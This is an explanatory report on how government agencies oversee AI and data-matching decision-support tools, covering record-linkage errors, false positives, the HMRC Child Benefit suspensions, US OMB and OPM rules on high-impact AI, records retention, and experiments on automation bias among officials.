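# Oversight of AI decision-support tools in civilian government agencies

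## What decision-support tools do in an agency, and where oversight can act

A decision-support tool is software that produces a score, flag, ranking, summary or draft to inform an official who formally makes a decision. Benefit offices, tax authorities, health agencies and personnel departments use these tools because they have more cases than their staff can read closely, and because the relevant facts are often in another agency's database. Many of the tools draw on a data-integration platform, software that links records from separate databases to the same person, firm or case. Oversight here means finding and correcting the tools' mistakes. The agencies share this work with auditors, courts and the people whose cases are at stake.

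Agencies use these tools for work as varied as hiring, investigation and epidemic response. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives the example of a résumé-screening tool that picks which candidates go on to interview. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the US Department of Justice lists machine-learning software that triages threats at FBI field offices. In epidemic response, analysts join vaccination records to health-care data to study vaccine safety. *Impact of Record-Linkage Errors in Covid-19 Vaccine-Safety Analyses using German Health-Care Data* (2023) simulates failed joins, which cause vaccinated people to be counted as unvaccinated.

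The line between decision support and full automation depends on what is left for the official to do. Canada's guide calls a decision fully automated when the system makes it alone, and partly automated when the system contributes in any way, even by giving an officer a score or a summary. The Canadian directive covers both (US federal rules are narrower and apply when the output is a principal basis for the decision). The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, is about as broad as the Canadian guide and includes systems that only supply facts by matching data. At the fully automated end, the Ombudsman reported in August 2025 on automatic decisions that cancelled job seekers' income support without considering their circumstances (International Ombudsman Institute, *Automation*). Many processes fall in between. *Data Governance for Generative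 and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which is useful because an agency can reserve the decision for an official while software determines nearly everything that leads up to it.

Tools also differ in where their criteria come from. In a fixed-rule system, people write the criteria, such as "flag any claimant who has been abroad for more than 12 weeks". A learned model derives its formula from past cases and scores a new claim by how closely it resembles earlier claims that turned out to be wrong. Rules are easier to check. Brookings contrasts a traditional database query, whose logic an administrator can trace step by step, with an AI flag whose reasoning may be hard to explain or reproduce. But a readable rule can still be bad, and it can become out of date. The International Ombudsman Institute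 headed its notice on the Australian cancellations "when the law is changed but the system isn't". A learned model carries over any errors or imbalances in the past cases. If investigators once looked mainly at one group of claimants, the known errors will come mainly from that group.

### One claim, from joined records to appeal

Maria Novak is an invented claimant. She receives a means-tested housing benefit, rents her flat and owns no property. Every month the benefit agency's platform links its list of claimants to the tax, address and land registers.

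This joining is called record linkage, and it consists of deciding whether two records belong to the same person. Where the registers share no common identity number, the software has to compare names, birth dates and addresses. Doidge, Christen and Harron (2021), in *Quality assessment in data linkage*, describe three families of method. Rule-based linkage joins two records if, say, surname, birth date and postcode all agree. Machine-learning methods train on pairs whose true status someone already knows, or group similar records into clusters. Score-based linkage, the third family, gives each field two probabilities:

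- *m*, the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person;
- *u*, the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people.

The ratio *m*/*u* measures how strongly an agreement between two records suggests a true match. The software usually adds the logarithms of these ratios into a match weight and links every pair above a threshold. Suppose surnames agree in 95% of true pairs (*m*). If a rare surname agrees in 0.01% of false pairs (*u*), the ratio is 9,500. If a common surname agrees in 1% of them, the ratio is only 95. Software that applies one average *u* to all surnames will therefore overstate the evidence that two records with the same common surname belong to one person.

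A looser matching threshold produces more false links, while a stricter one misses more true links. Doidge and colleagues give the example of tracing people exposed to an infectious disease, where some false links are acceptable because staff can remove them later. When contacting people about a sensitive health condition, avoiding false links matters more. A loose threshold gives an agency looking for undeclared assets more leads, but the people it links wrongly bear the consequences. Error rates also depend on the quality of the registers. In *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026), a simulation of linking German registers, errors in the records did most to increase missed links, and duplicate records increased false ones. Linkage errors also affect some groups more than others. *Big Data is not the New Oil* (2021) notes that they depend on the values in the identifying fields,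 which differ between subpopulations, and Doidge and colleagues list age, gender, ethnicity and socioeconomic status among the traits commonly associated with linkage error.

The land register lists another Maria Novak, born in the same year, who owns a flat in a distant city. The platform links that flat to the claimant. The risk tool then finds an undeclared property, the claimant's score passes the cut-off, and the tool flags her claim. An official opens the case and sees a high score next to the words "undeclared property". The two look like separate pieces of evidence, but both rest on the same link. The official suspends the benefit and sends a letter demanding repayment of two years of payments. Novak has to show that she does not own the flat, but the letter does not identify it. If she misses the deadline, the agency closes the case as fraud, and the next version of a learned model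 may train on it as a confirmed example.

Much the same thing happened in the United States. *Mismatched and Mistaken* (Mancini, Lang and Wu, 2021) describes how the Social Security Administration began in fiscal year 2018 to search a commercial database, Accurint, on a wide scale for real estate that recipients of Supplemental Security Income had not declared. Supplemental Security Income is a subsistence benefit for poor people who are old or disabled. A computer program gave recipients an error score, and the agency ran the high scorers through Accurint, which according to the paper needed only a first and last name to report a match. In March 2018 the agency told Teresa Sims, a disabled woman in Minnesota, that her payments would stop, partly because of three properties in a county six hours away that she had never visited. The agency already had her address history in its files. Her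 lawyer found that the properties belonged to a couple who had married in 1990, when Sims was seven, and that two of the three deeds gave the wife a middle initial, which Sims does not have. The agency still rejected her first appeal for lack of "proofs". It reversed its decision after she had gone six months without the benefit and lost her public health insurance.

In its procedures, the agency told staff to treat an Accurint match only as a lead. Mancini and colleagues write for advocacy groups and collected their cases from lawyers, so their account is good evidence of how a wrong match gets passed along, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

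### Base rates and false positives

Even when every record is joined correctly, a tool can flag mostly people who have done nothing wrong. This can happen when the base rate, the share of all cases that have the property the tool looks for, is low. Suppose an agency pays 100,000 claims, of which 1% are wrong, and its tool catches 90% of the wrong claims and clears 95% of the rest. The tool would flag 900 wrong claims and 4,950 correct ones.

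| | Wrong claims | Sound claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Cleared | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags, about 15%, are right. The other 4,950 are false positives. A vendor could truthfully call this tool 95% accurate, because it sorts 94,950 claims correctly, but software that flagged no claims would be 99% accurate. Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends heavily on the base rate. If 10% of claims were wrong, two-thirds of the flags would be right. If 1% were wrong, the tool would have to clear about 99.1% of sound claims for half its flags to be right.

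A British scheme came close to that last figure. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, and in 2024 it tested a way to find claimants who had moved abroad. The Home Office compared a random sample of 200,000 claimants with airline passenger data and returned as matches those who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) shows that HMRC investigated 4,183 of these matches and confirmed 2,245 claimants as ineligible, or 54%. About 99% of the claimants not confirmed as ineligible were therefore never flagged, but 46% of the matches investigated were wrong.

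HMRC ended payments to people who did not answer its letters, so those it counted as ineligible may include some who were entitled but never replied. HMRC also opened enquiries only on matches, so the pilot could not measure how many emigrants the travel data had missed. To find out, an agency has to investigate a random sample of the claims its tool has cleared. The sample must be large because few cleared claims are wrong, only about one in 940 in the worked example.

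### Where oversight can act

The official who reads each flag is the safeguard against sending wrongful letters to the 4,950 sound claimants. If officials uphold every correct flag and reject nine in ten of the false ones, they still send 495 wrongful letters, more than a third of all letters sent. They may well do worse because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias leads people to act on wrong outputs (errors of commission) and to overlook problems that the machine failed to flag (errors of omission). *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, takes this distinction from earlier research on automation. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

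Review also depends on what the reviewer can see. In HMRC's pilot, experienced staff searched payroll records for signs that a claimant was still working in Britain, and this check removed 527 matches before anyone's payments stopped. When the staff planned for the wider rollout in August 2025 were delayed, HMRC brought in temporary workers, judged the payroll check too hard for them and moved it to the end of the process. It then suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. By April 2026, 59% had either proved their eligibility or passed a payroll check, and HMRC had confirmed 38% as ineligible, down from 54% in the pilot. Part of that fall may reflect leniency, because HMRC had begun to accept confirmation by telephone. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, since staff made each suspension by hand. Staff did make those decisions, but without the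 payroll records, which were the evidence most likely to contradict the flag.

The official's review is one of six points at which someone can catch a tool's mistakes.

| Point | Who acts | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Contracting, legal and technical staff; data-sharing boards | The data sources and matching criteria; a contractual right to test the tool and read its logs |
| Testing | The agency's analysts or independent testers | Cases with known answers; rates of false and missed flags for each group; the staffing planned for real use |
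| Official's review | The caseworker | The records behind the flag and the strength of the match; time and authority to overrule it |
| Monitoring | Programme managers, internal auditors | Results for flagged cases and for a random sample of cleared ones; reversals on appeal; a log of changes to the process |
| Outside audit | Audit offices, ombudsmen, legislatures | The audit trail, meaning a stored log of what staff asked the tool, what it returned and what they did next |
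| Appeal | The person affected, an adviser, a tribunal or court | Notice that a tool played a part; the specific record relied on; reasons; a way to correct the source |

Procurement matters more for oversight than it may appear. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of US federal AI uses that are fully deployed and have a stated developer. If the contract does not give the agency access to the matching criteria, the agency may be unable to explain a flag later. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide states that hiring an outside provider does not relieve the agency of its duties.

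Testing cannot find every wrong link, whatever the contract requires. Doidge and colleagues note that every technique for checking linkage is partial or indirect, because an agency that could identify all its wrong links would already have corrected them. Testers can still learn a good deal by entering records that should match nothing and counting the links that come back. They also have to test the process the agency will actually use. HMRC's pilot used experienced staff and 12 months of travel data. The rollout lacked experienced staff, and its Home Office match went back five years, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only after it had begun.

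HMRC tracked the losses the scheme prevented but did not directly measure its effects on claimants. The warning came from a rise in phone calls about the scheme, from 132 handled in the week of 15 September 2025 to 2,156 in the week of 13 October. HMRC also monitored complaints about Child Benefit as a whole, but these did not rise.

The outside bodies either had too narrow a remit or started too late. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but its remit did not cover what HMRC did with a match, and HMRC did not tell the board that the payroll check had been removed. Parliament's Treasury Committee took up the issue within weeks. The National Audit Office published its findings in June 2026, eight months after the trouble surfaced, and the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) opened a further inquiry to build on them. Such work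 comes too late for families that have already gone without the money, but it can change the next rollout. HMRC now gives claimants a month to reply before it suspends payments.

For that family the remedy is an appeal, which works only for people who can use it in time. When Mancini and colleagues wrote, a recipient of Supplemental Security Income had 60 days to appeal a suspension, but payments continued during the appeal only if it arrived within 10 days, plus five for mailing. Sims needed a few weeks to find someone who could help her with the letter, and by then her payments had stopped.

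## US federal rules and the test of whether AI is the basis of a decision

US federal agencies must test and monitor a decision-support tool, and give people a way to appeal, if the tool counts as high-impact AI. These rules come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), the memo now in force from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memos bind federal agencies on AI use. A tool is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services. OMB does not define "principal basis", and each agency applies the test to its own tools.

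### What the memo covers

M-25-21 applies to the executive branch, including independent regulators. It does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not follow its rules for high-impact uses. OMB says the memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot rely on it alone to sue an agency that skipped a required test.

OMB defines AI largely by how a system works rather than by how much harm it can do. The definition includes machine learning and generative AI but excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". M-25-21 would therefore not cover an agency's use of a fixed rule like the one behind HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions. It does cover a learned model with only a few variables, because the definition does not exclude systems for being simple.

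OMB applies the memo only to functions that use or rely on AI, so it can cover some parts of a data-integration platform and not others. In the invented case of Maria Novak, a platform linked her to a stranger's flat. The memo would not cover a fixed rule that joins records by name and birth year, but it would cover a learned risk score that uses the joined records. The agency might still find the bad link, because it would have to assess the quality of the data used for the score.

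The test for high-impact AI has two parts. The output must be a principal basis for a decision or action, and that decision or action must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
- access to critical government resources or services;
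- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information.

OMB also lists 15 purposes for which it presumes that AI is high-impact. They include public benefits, including decisions on eligibility, fraud detection and penalties, and federal employment, from the screening of applicants to pay, discipline and dismissal. Medical diagnosis and risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement and immigration are also listed. Outbreak surveillance and epidemic forecasting are not, so a health agency would usually have to classify a tool for either purpose under the general definition.

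OMB worded the presumption awkwardly. The memo lists purposes for which AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision is presumed high-impact. Read literally, the presumption applies only to tools that already meet the hardest part of the test. But the memo also requires an official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact to document that conclusion, which makes sense only if the purpose alone triggers the presumption.

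### The seven minimum practices

For high-impact AI, agencies must follow seven minimum practices.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test the tool and plan for its risks in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes | An agency without access to the code, model or data may query the tool and study its outputs, or send test data to the vendor |
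| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, benefits, data quality, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights; an official signs to accept the risk | The independent reviewer works for the same agency, though not on the tool's development |
| Monitoring | Look for harm, and for changes in the tool, its data or its context | "Where feasible" |
| Training | Train operators periodically to interpret the specific tool's output | The agency decides how often |
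| Human oversight | Provide oversight and accountability suited to the use, and a fail-safe | The fail-safe applies only when practicable and consistent with existing practice |
| Appeals | Offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate"; an existing appeal process will do |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use the comments | "Where appropriate" |

Agencies that take these practices seriously should catch many mistakes. The assessment must compare the tool with the agency's existing process, and the agency must reassess after a significant modification, which includes a change in the context or scope of use under OMB's definition. HMRC's decision to move its payroll check to the end of the process would have met that definition if HMRC had been a US agency using AI. But OMB sets no maximum error rate for tools, and it does not require agencies to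 investigate a sample of the cases a tool has cleared. Agencies also do not have to tell people that AI played a part in decisions about them, although people who do not know this can hardly contest the tool's output.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they follow the practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function. OMB can ask for the documentation, but the memo sets no penalty for agencies that keep using noncompliant AI.

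### Pilots, waivers and determinations

An agency has several ways to use AI in a sensitive area without following all seven practices. Pilots are exempt if they are "of limited scale and duration", which OMB does not quantify. The agency's chief AI officer, a senior official each agency must appoint to promote and govern its AI use, has to certify the pilot. People who deal with the AI should be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable.

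The chief AI officer can also waive one or more practices for a particular tool. To do so, the officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that tool in its context, that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year.

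To determine that a tool is not high-impact, an "appropriate agency official" notifies the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the document if it asks. M-25-21 does not require a risk assessment for this step. An agency that wants to avoid the minimum practices can therefore do so more easily with this determination than with a waiver, and the determination removes all seven practices at once.

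The public also learns less about determinations. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination and each waiver, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gives instructions and a deadline only for publishing waivers. The guidance also governs the use-case inventory, a list of AI uses that each agency must publish every year. Agencies must answer the inventory's questions about testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals only for fully deployed uses that they themselves have classed as high-impact. They do not have to answer them for pilots or for tools they have determined to be outside that category.

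The Department of Homeland Security's own rules allow much wider waivers. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that, under a directive in effect since September, the department's chief AI officer can waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. A waiver must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions for waiving the minimum practices should still apply. Those conditions don't obviously protect bans the department wrote itself, such as the one on improper large-scale monitoring of individuals.

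### What OMB kept from 2024 and what it dropped

M-25-21 replaced *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which OMB issued in 2024 under the Biden administration as memo M-24-10. The older memo already provided for chief AI officers, inventories, impact assessments and waivers, and it already included the principal-basis test. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the guidance in the two memos as similar, and they do share a similar structure. OMB merged the 2024 categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into a single high-impact category and moved the compliance deadline from 1 December 2024 to 3 April 2026.

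The safeguards for individuals changed more. Under M-24-10, an agency using rights-impacting AI had to tell people when the AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denied benefit or a finding of fraud. It also had to test whether the tool performed significantly worse for some demographic groups and offer ways to opt out. Operators' training specifically had to address automation bias. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency could not use the tool. M-25-21 mentions notice and opting out only for pilots. Agencies still have to describe how they plan to mitigate unlawful discrimination, but they are no longer explicitly required to test for differences between demographic groups.

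OMB also loosened control over classification. In 2024, only the chief AI officer could decide that a presumed use fell outside the rules, and the officer had to document a risk assessment and report to OMB within 30 days. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy research group, considers the 2025 memo more flexible and agency-driven, and therefore harder to implement consistently. Two agencies can now reach opposite conclusions about the same tool without OMB comparing their reasons.

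No later OMB memo appears to have replaced M-25-21. The White House list of memos, which runs to late June 2026, has only one later entry with AI in its title, M-26-04. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), as that memo is titled, covers large language models and supplements OMB's purchasing memo, M-25-22. Federal personnel officials still treated M-25-21 as the controlling text in August 2026.

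### What "principal basis" could mean

OMB says an agency can classify a use of AI as high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so putting an official at the end of the process does not by itself rule out that classification. But footnote 27 adds that AI can be part of a decision process in a sensitive area without being high-impact, if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. OMB's wording, "a principal basis", also allows a decision to have more than one.

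These hints leave room for two different tests. The first is influence, or whether the decision would probably have been different without the output. The second is justification, or whether the reasons for the decision stand without the output. Suppose a tool summarises an application and omits a relevant job, and an official rejects the applicant for lack of experience. The summary may well have changed the outcome, but the official's stated reason refers to the applicant's experience, not the summary.

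The answer also depends on which decision the agency examines. In Novak's case, officials could say that they suspended her benefit because of a land-register entry, and that the risk score only led them to it. But the decision to open her file rested almost entirely on the score. If opening a file has a significant effect on her, the score was a principal basis for that action, whatever justified the suspension. An agency that examines only the final letter could easily miss this earlier decision. OMB's list of presumed uses supports examining it, because the list includes fraud detection itself.

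### Résumé screening under the personnel office's reading

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, gives the most detailed official reading of the phrase. Its memo of 27 August, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), adopts a version of the justification test. In OPM's view, an output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. OPM argues that this review supplies "the decision's own justification", and does not rely on the mere presence of a human. OPM consulted OMB on the memo but notes that the memo's views are not official OMB determinations and that M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

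Suppose an agency advertises a post that requires a year of specialised experience, and 400 people apply. A language model reads each application, writes a paragraph on whether the applicant has the experience and cites the pages it used. A personnel specialist then decides who is qualified.

OPM's first step is to check the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Screening applicants is on the list, so OPM has to treat the tool as high-impact unless it can document that the tool does not meet the definition.

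The next step is the principal-basis test. For screening, OPM sets these conditions:

- the AI finds, extracts and summarises material from the application against the eligibility criteria;
- an authorised official reviews the whole package, including but not limited to the summary, and decides on that basis;
- the official justifies the decision from the underlying record, and would reach the same result from the source documents.

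The tool's outputs must also identify the documents behind each determination, and the official must be able to open them. The agency must establish the tool's accuracy through sampling and quality assurance, with particular attention to decisions that remove an applicant. If the agency meets all the conditions, an official records the determination and notifies the chief AI officer, and the seven minimum practices then do not apply.

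OPM limits this reading. If officials merely "ratify AI outputs" without examining the application themselves, the output is a principal basis for the decision and the agency must treat the use as high-impact. The classification therefore depends on how the specialist works in practice, which can change after the agency files its determination.

Time pressure makes this a real possibility. If a full application takes 12 minutes to read, 400 of them take 80 hours. At two minutes for each summary, the specialist would finish in a little over 13. Highlighting can speed up honest reading, but to save that much time the specialist would have to skip most of the material. An applicant might have handled insurance claims for 14 months under a vague job title, and the model might overlook the job and report no specialised experience. A specialist who read only the summary and the cited pages would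 reject her, and could truthfully cite those pages as the reason.

OPM's wording is also somewhat unclear about how much an official must read. OPM asks for review of "the entirety of the package" but also for enough sampling "to support the official's reliance" on the tool. An official who has read everything has little need to rely on the tool. OPM may intend sampling as a second safeguard, but a busy office could take it as permission to read less.

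OPM works through other hiring tasks in the same way.

| Use of AI | Usually not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting qualification requirements and interview questions | Officials revise the draft and validate it against the job's actual duties | The agency does not perform and document that validation before use |
| Proposing which applicants are unqualified, or explaining a match | The official checks the application and records an independent conclusion | The official's reasons merely restate the AI's |
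| Scoring or ranking candidates | Each score traces to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers, and an official certifies it | The official cannot review how the tool reached the score |
| Checking the file before a job offer | The AI points out missing papers or procedural errors, and staff verify them | The output affects a candidate's rating, ranking or performance-based eligibility |

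Scoring is the hardest of these to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "principal basis", because a ranked list largely determines whom a manager considers. Yet OPM accepts that a tool may fall outside the high-impact category even when it is the only scorer, if an official can trace and certify each score. This check works when the plan awards, say, ten points for a year of supervisory experience, because the official can recompute the points. The official can recompute much less when the score is for the quality of a written answer. They can read the explanation and find it reasonable, but they might have found a different score equally reasonable.

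### Speed against safeguards

OPM wants agencies to use AI more in hiring because hiring is slow. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, reports an average of 87 days against a target of 80. He argues that agencies have been "overly cautious" and treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. He blames incentives, because an employee who tries a new tool risks being accused of misuse, while others in the agency benefit from faster hiring. Delay also harms others, including applicants waiting for an offer and offices that cannot fill a post. He writes that when an agency checks minimum qualifications, the job requirements and the résumé determine the outcome, and AI that highlights the relevant lines only supports the decision.

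Delay does real harm, and the example is fair when the criteria are clear and the official actually reads the résumé. But Starr does not say how many of the 87 days are spent on screening, or how many AI would save. He also cites no evidence for his claim that AI alongside human judgement "leads to better outcomes".

Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, raises the main objection. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), he welcomes the clear instructions but objects to how OPM applies the principal-basis test. Agencies had often reasoned in their inventories that a tool is not high-impact if it does not make the decision directly. This reasoning can exempt a tool from the safeguards even when it has a large effect on the outcome. One of his examples is the evaluation of individual applicants, where summaries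 and recommendations will probably strongly influence the decision. He adds that agencies can still use a tool labeled high-impact if they apply sensible safeguards. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) had already described the first year under M-25-21 as progress on paper with gaps in practice.

OPM calls its inquiry "functional, not formal" and accepts that an output can be a principal basis for a decision even when a human formally approves the result. It warns that adverse recommendations need particular care and reminds agencies that they may adopt high-impact tools. It also lists duties that apply even when a tool is found not to be high-impact. Agencies must still follow existing regulations on job analysis and validation. Before using the AI, and periodically afterwards, they must verify that it applies veterans' preference correctly and that its steps are accessible to disabled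 applicants. Each hiring action must remain auditable, and applicants must keep any existing means of asking for reconsideration.

The remaining objection is that an official can read a package sincerely and still be influenced by the AI summary they read first. Experiments on résumé screening have measured how far people follow AI recommendations. OPM's test identifies officials who do not review the package, but it has more trouble identifying those who review it and are swayed by the summary, because their reasons will refer to the record and appear independent.

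The determination that a tool is not high-impact depends on officials reviewing applications independently. The agency could check whether they do so through the testing, monitoring and internal review in the minimum practices, but M-25-21 no longer requires those practices once the agency files the determination. OPM partly makes up for this by asking for sampling, and its model form commits an agency to revisit the determination if tests or audits show that the review controls have failed. However, the form is optional, and the agency that benefits from the determination also judges the evidence for it.

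### What records would show independent review

When the AI proposes rejections or explains matches, OPM requires the rationale to cite the application material and the job criteria, and the hiring file to contain the official's independent conclusion. These entries can help an applicant challenge a rejection, but they are weak evidence that the official's conclusion was independent. OPM also requires the AI to cite its source documents, so an official can copy the AI's citations along with its conclusion.

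An auditor who wanted to know whether officials had really reviewed the applications would need more:

- the AI output as the official saw it, with the prompt and the version of the model;
- a log of which documents the official opened, and when;
- the official's reasons, and a count of the cases in which officials overruled the tool;
- a random sample of applications that another official judged without seeing the AI output.

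The auditor can use the original output to tell whether the official's reasons merely restate the AI's, which is OPM's criterion for some uses. The access log is mainly useful for showing that no independent review took place, because an official who never opened the résumé can't have reviewed it, but an open file does not prove that anyone read it.

A low rate of overruling could reflect a good tool or inattentive officials, so it means little unless it is compared with the results of the blind sample. Suppose the sample suggests that the tool is wrong about 50 of every 1,000 applications, and officials overrule it five times per 1,000. Even if they were right all five times, they missed 45 of the 50 errors, or 90%. The sample has to include applicants whom the tool rejected, or it will miss people like the claims handler with the vague job title.

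OPM does not tell agencies to keep all these materials. It asks for sampling and auditable hiring actions, but it mentions audit logs only as one possible safeguard in its model waiver request. Waivers are relevant only to high-impact tools. For other tools, federal records law largely determines whether the original output and the access log are kept.

### When agencies must keep AI logs

Six days before the OPM memo, the National Archives and Records Administration, which regulates how agencies keep and destroy records, issued *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026). Under the guidance, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether prompts, outputs and audit trails become records depends on how the agency uses them, including whether officials relied on the material in making a decision, shared it or put it into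 an agency system. Each agency decides for itself which materials are records. The question affects many people, as the government's discounted AI deals had more than 3.4 million users in May, according to an official cited in Will's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (2026).

An AI summary that a specialist saves in the hiring file and uses to reject someone would probably be a record under this guidance. The audit trail behind the summary may not be. The National Archives writes that a trail is not a federal record just because the AI system keeps it, but it becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation. A trail that an employee keeps only as a personal reminder is probably not a record. Some products also let users switch the trail off.

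Logs that would reveal careless review are useful mainly to investigators, but an agency might not treat them as records until an investigation begins. By then it may have deleted them, because agencies can dispose of non-record material without an approved schedule.

Agencies may not keep even the records they create for long. The National Archives allows them to destroy "intermediary" records, which they use to create a later record, once the later record exists. An agency might classify the AI summary as intermediary and delete it once the specialist has written the determination. An auditor would then have the official's reasons but no summary to compare them with. Agencies can also destroy "transitory" records, which they need for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial obligation, as soon as they no longer need them.

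Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight if they fail to create records of their use of AI. The danger is clearest for screening tools outside the high-impact category, where the minimum practices do not require the agency to produce other evidence. Still, the guidance does not tell agencies to delete anything. It covers only the Federal Records Act, not duties to preserve evidence for a lawsuit. It also restates that agencies' record-keeping policies must allow proper scrutiny by Congress and protect the legal rights of people affected by government actions.

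An agency could use National Archives guidance to keep the records an auditor needs. The guidance advises treating AI material as a federal record when the agency needs it for legal or business reasons. An agency that relies on OPM's reading has such a reason, because it must be able to show that its officials reviewed applications independently. The guidance gives a close parallel from freedom-of-information work, where an agency may require staff to add their document-search prompts to each case file in case it has to explain the search later. A personnel office could adopt the same rule for screening and keep the AI output and the access log with the hiring file for as long as it keeps the file.

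## Experiments on how people use AI recommendations

An agency's files seldom show whether a recommendation changed an official's mind. Experiments can, because researchers control what the tool recommends and can give some participants different advice or none. Researchers have looked mainly for automation bias and for selective adherence, which means following a recommendation more readily when it matches what one already believes, such as a stereotype. Some studies find that people follow AI too much and others that they follow it too little, while a Dutch experiment on 1,345 civil servants found neither automation bias nor selective adherence.

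### Civil servants and police officers

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. If people defer more to algorithms than to human experts, the first group should have followed the prediction more often. In the first study, which had 605 participants, they did not.

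The second study, with 904 participants, confirmed this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This difference was about the same whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

For the third study, which appeared in the 2023 journal version, the researchers recruited civil servants. They again found no automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either. They ran the study shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group of civil servants tested before the scandal. Officials may also differ from the public in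 training or in how quickly they guess what a researcher is looking for.

Here, "no automation bias" means only that people deferred to the algorithm no more than they did to a human expert. They could still have deferred too much to both, for example by accepting wrong flags from the algorithm as readily as wrong tips from a colleague.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, showed Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Officers can therefore reject bad advice when they know better, but a mistaken hunch can just as easily lead them to reject good advice. This kind of review is also weakest when the tool and the officer make the same mistake, because nobody then has a reason to look again.

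### Professionals, volunteers and cadets

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that measured how much of a loan they would pay back. Each professional's pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

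About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans mildly. The researchers warned this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants largely ignored both systems. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use advice that would help. The warning made no visible difference, since participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one.

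Even this weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. Deciding alone, they favoured women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women, while Italians were also at a disadvantage. A reviewer can disagree with a tool nearly half the time and still pass on its bias, because a small but consistent influence adds up over many decisions. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, but no more with an AI than without one, so the experiment gives little support to the fear that AI advice amplifies a reviewer's prejudice.

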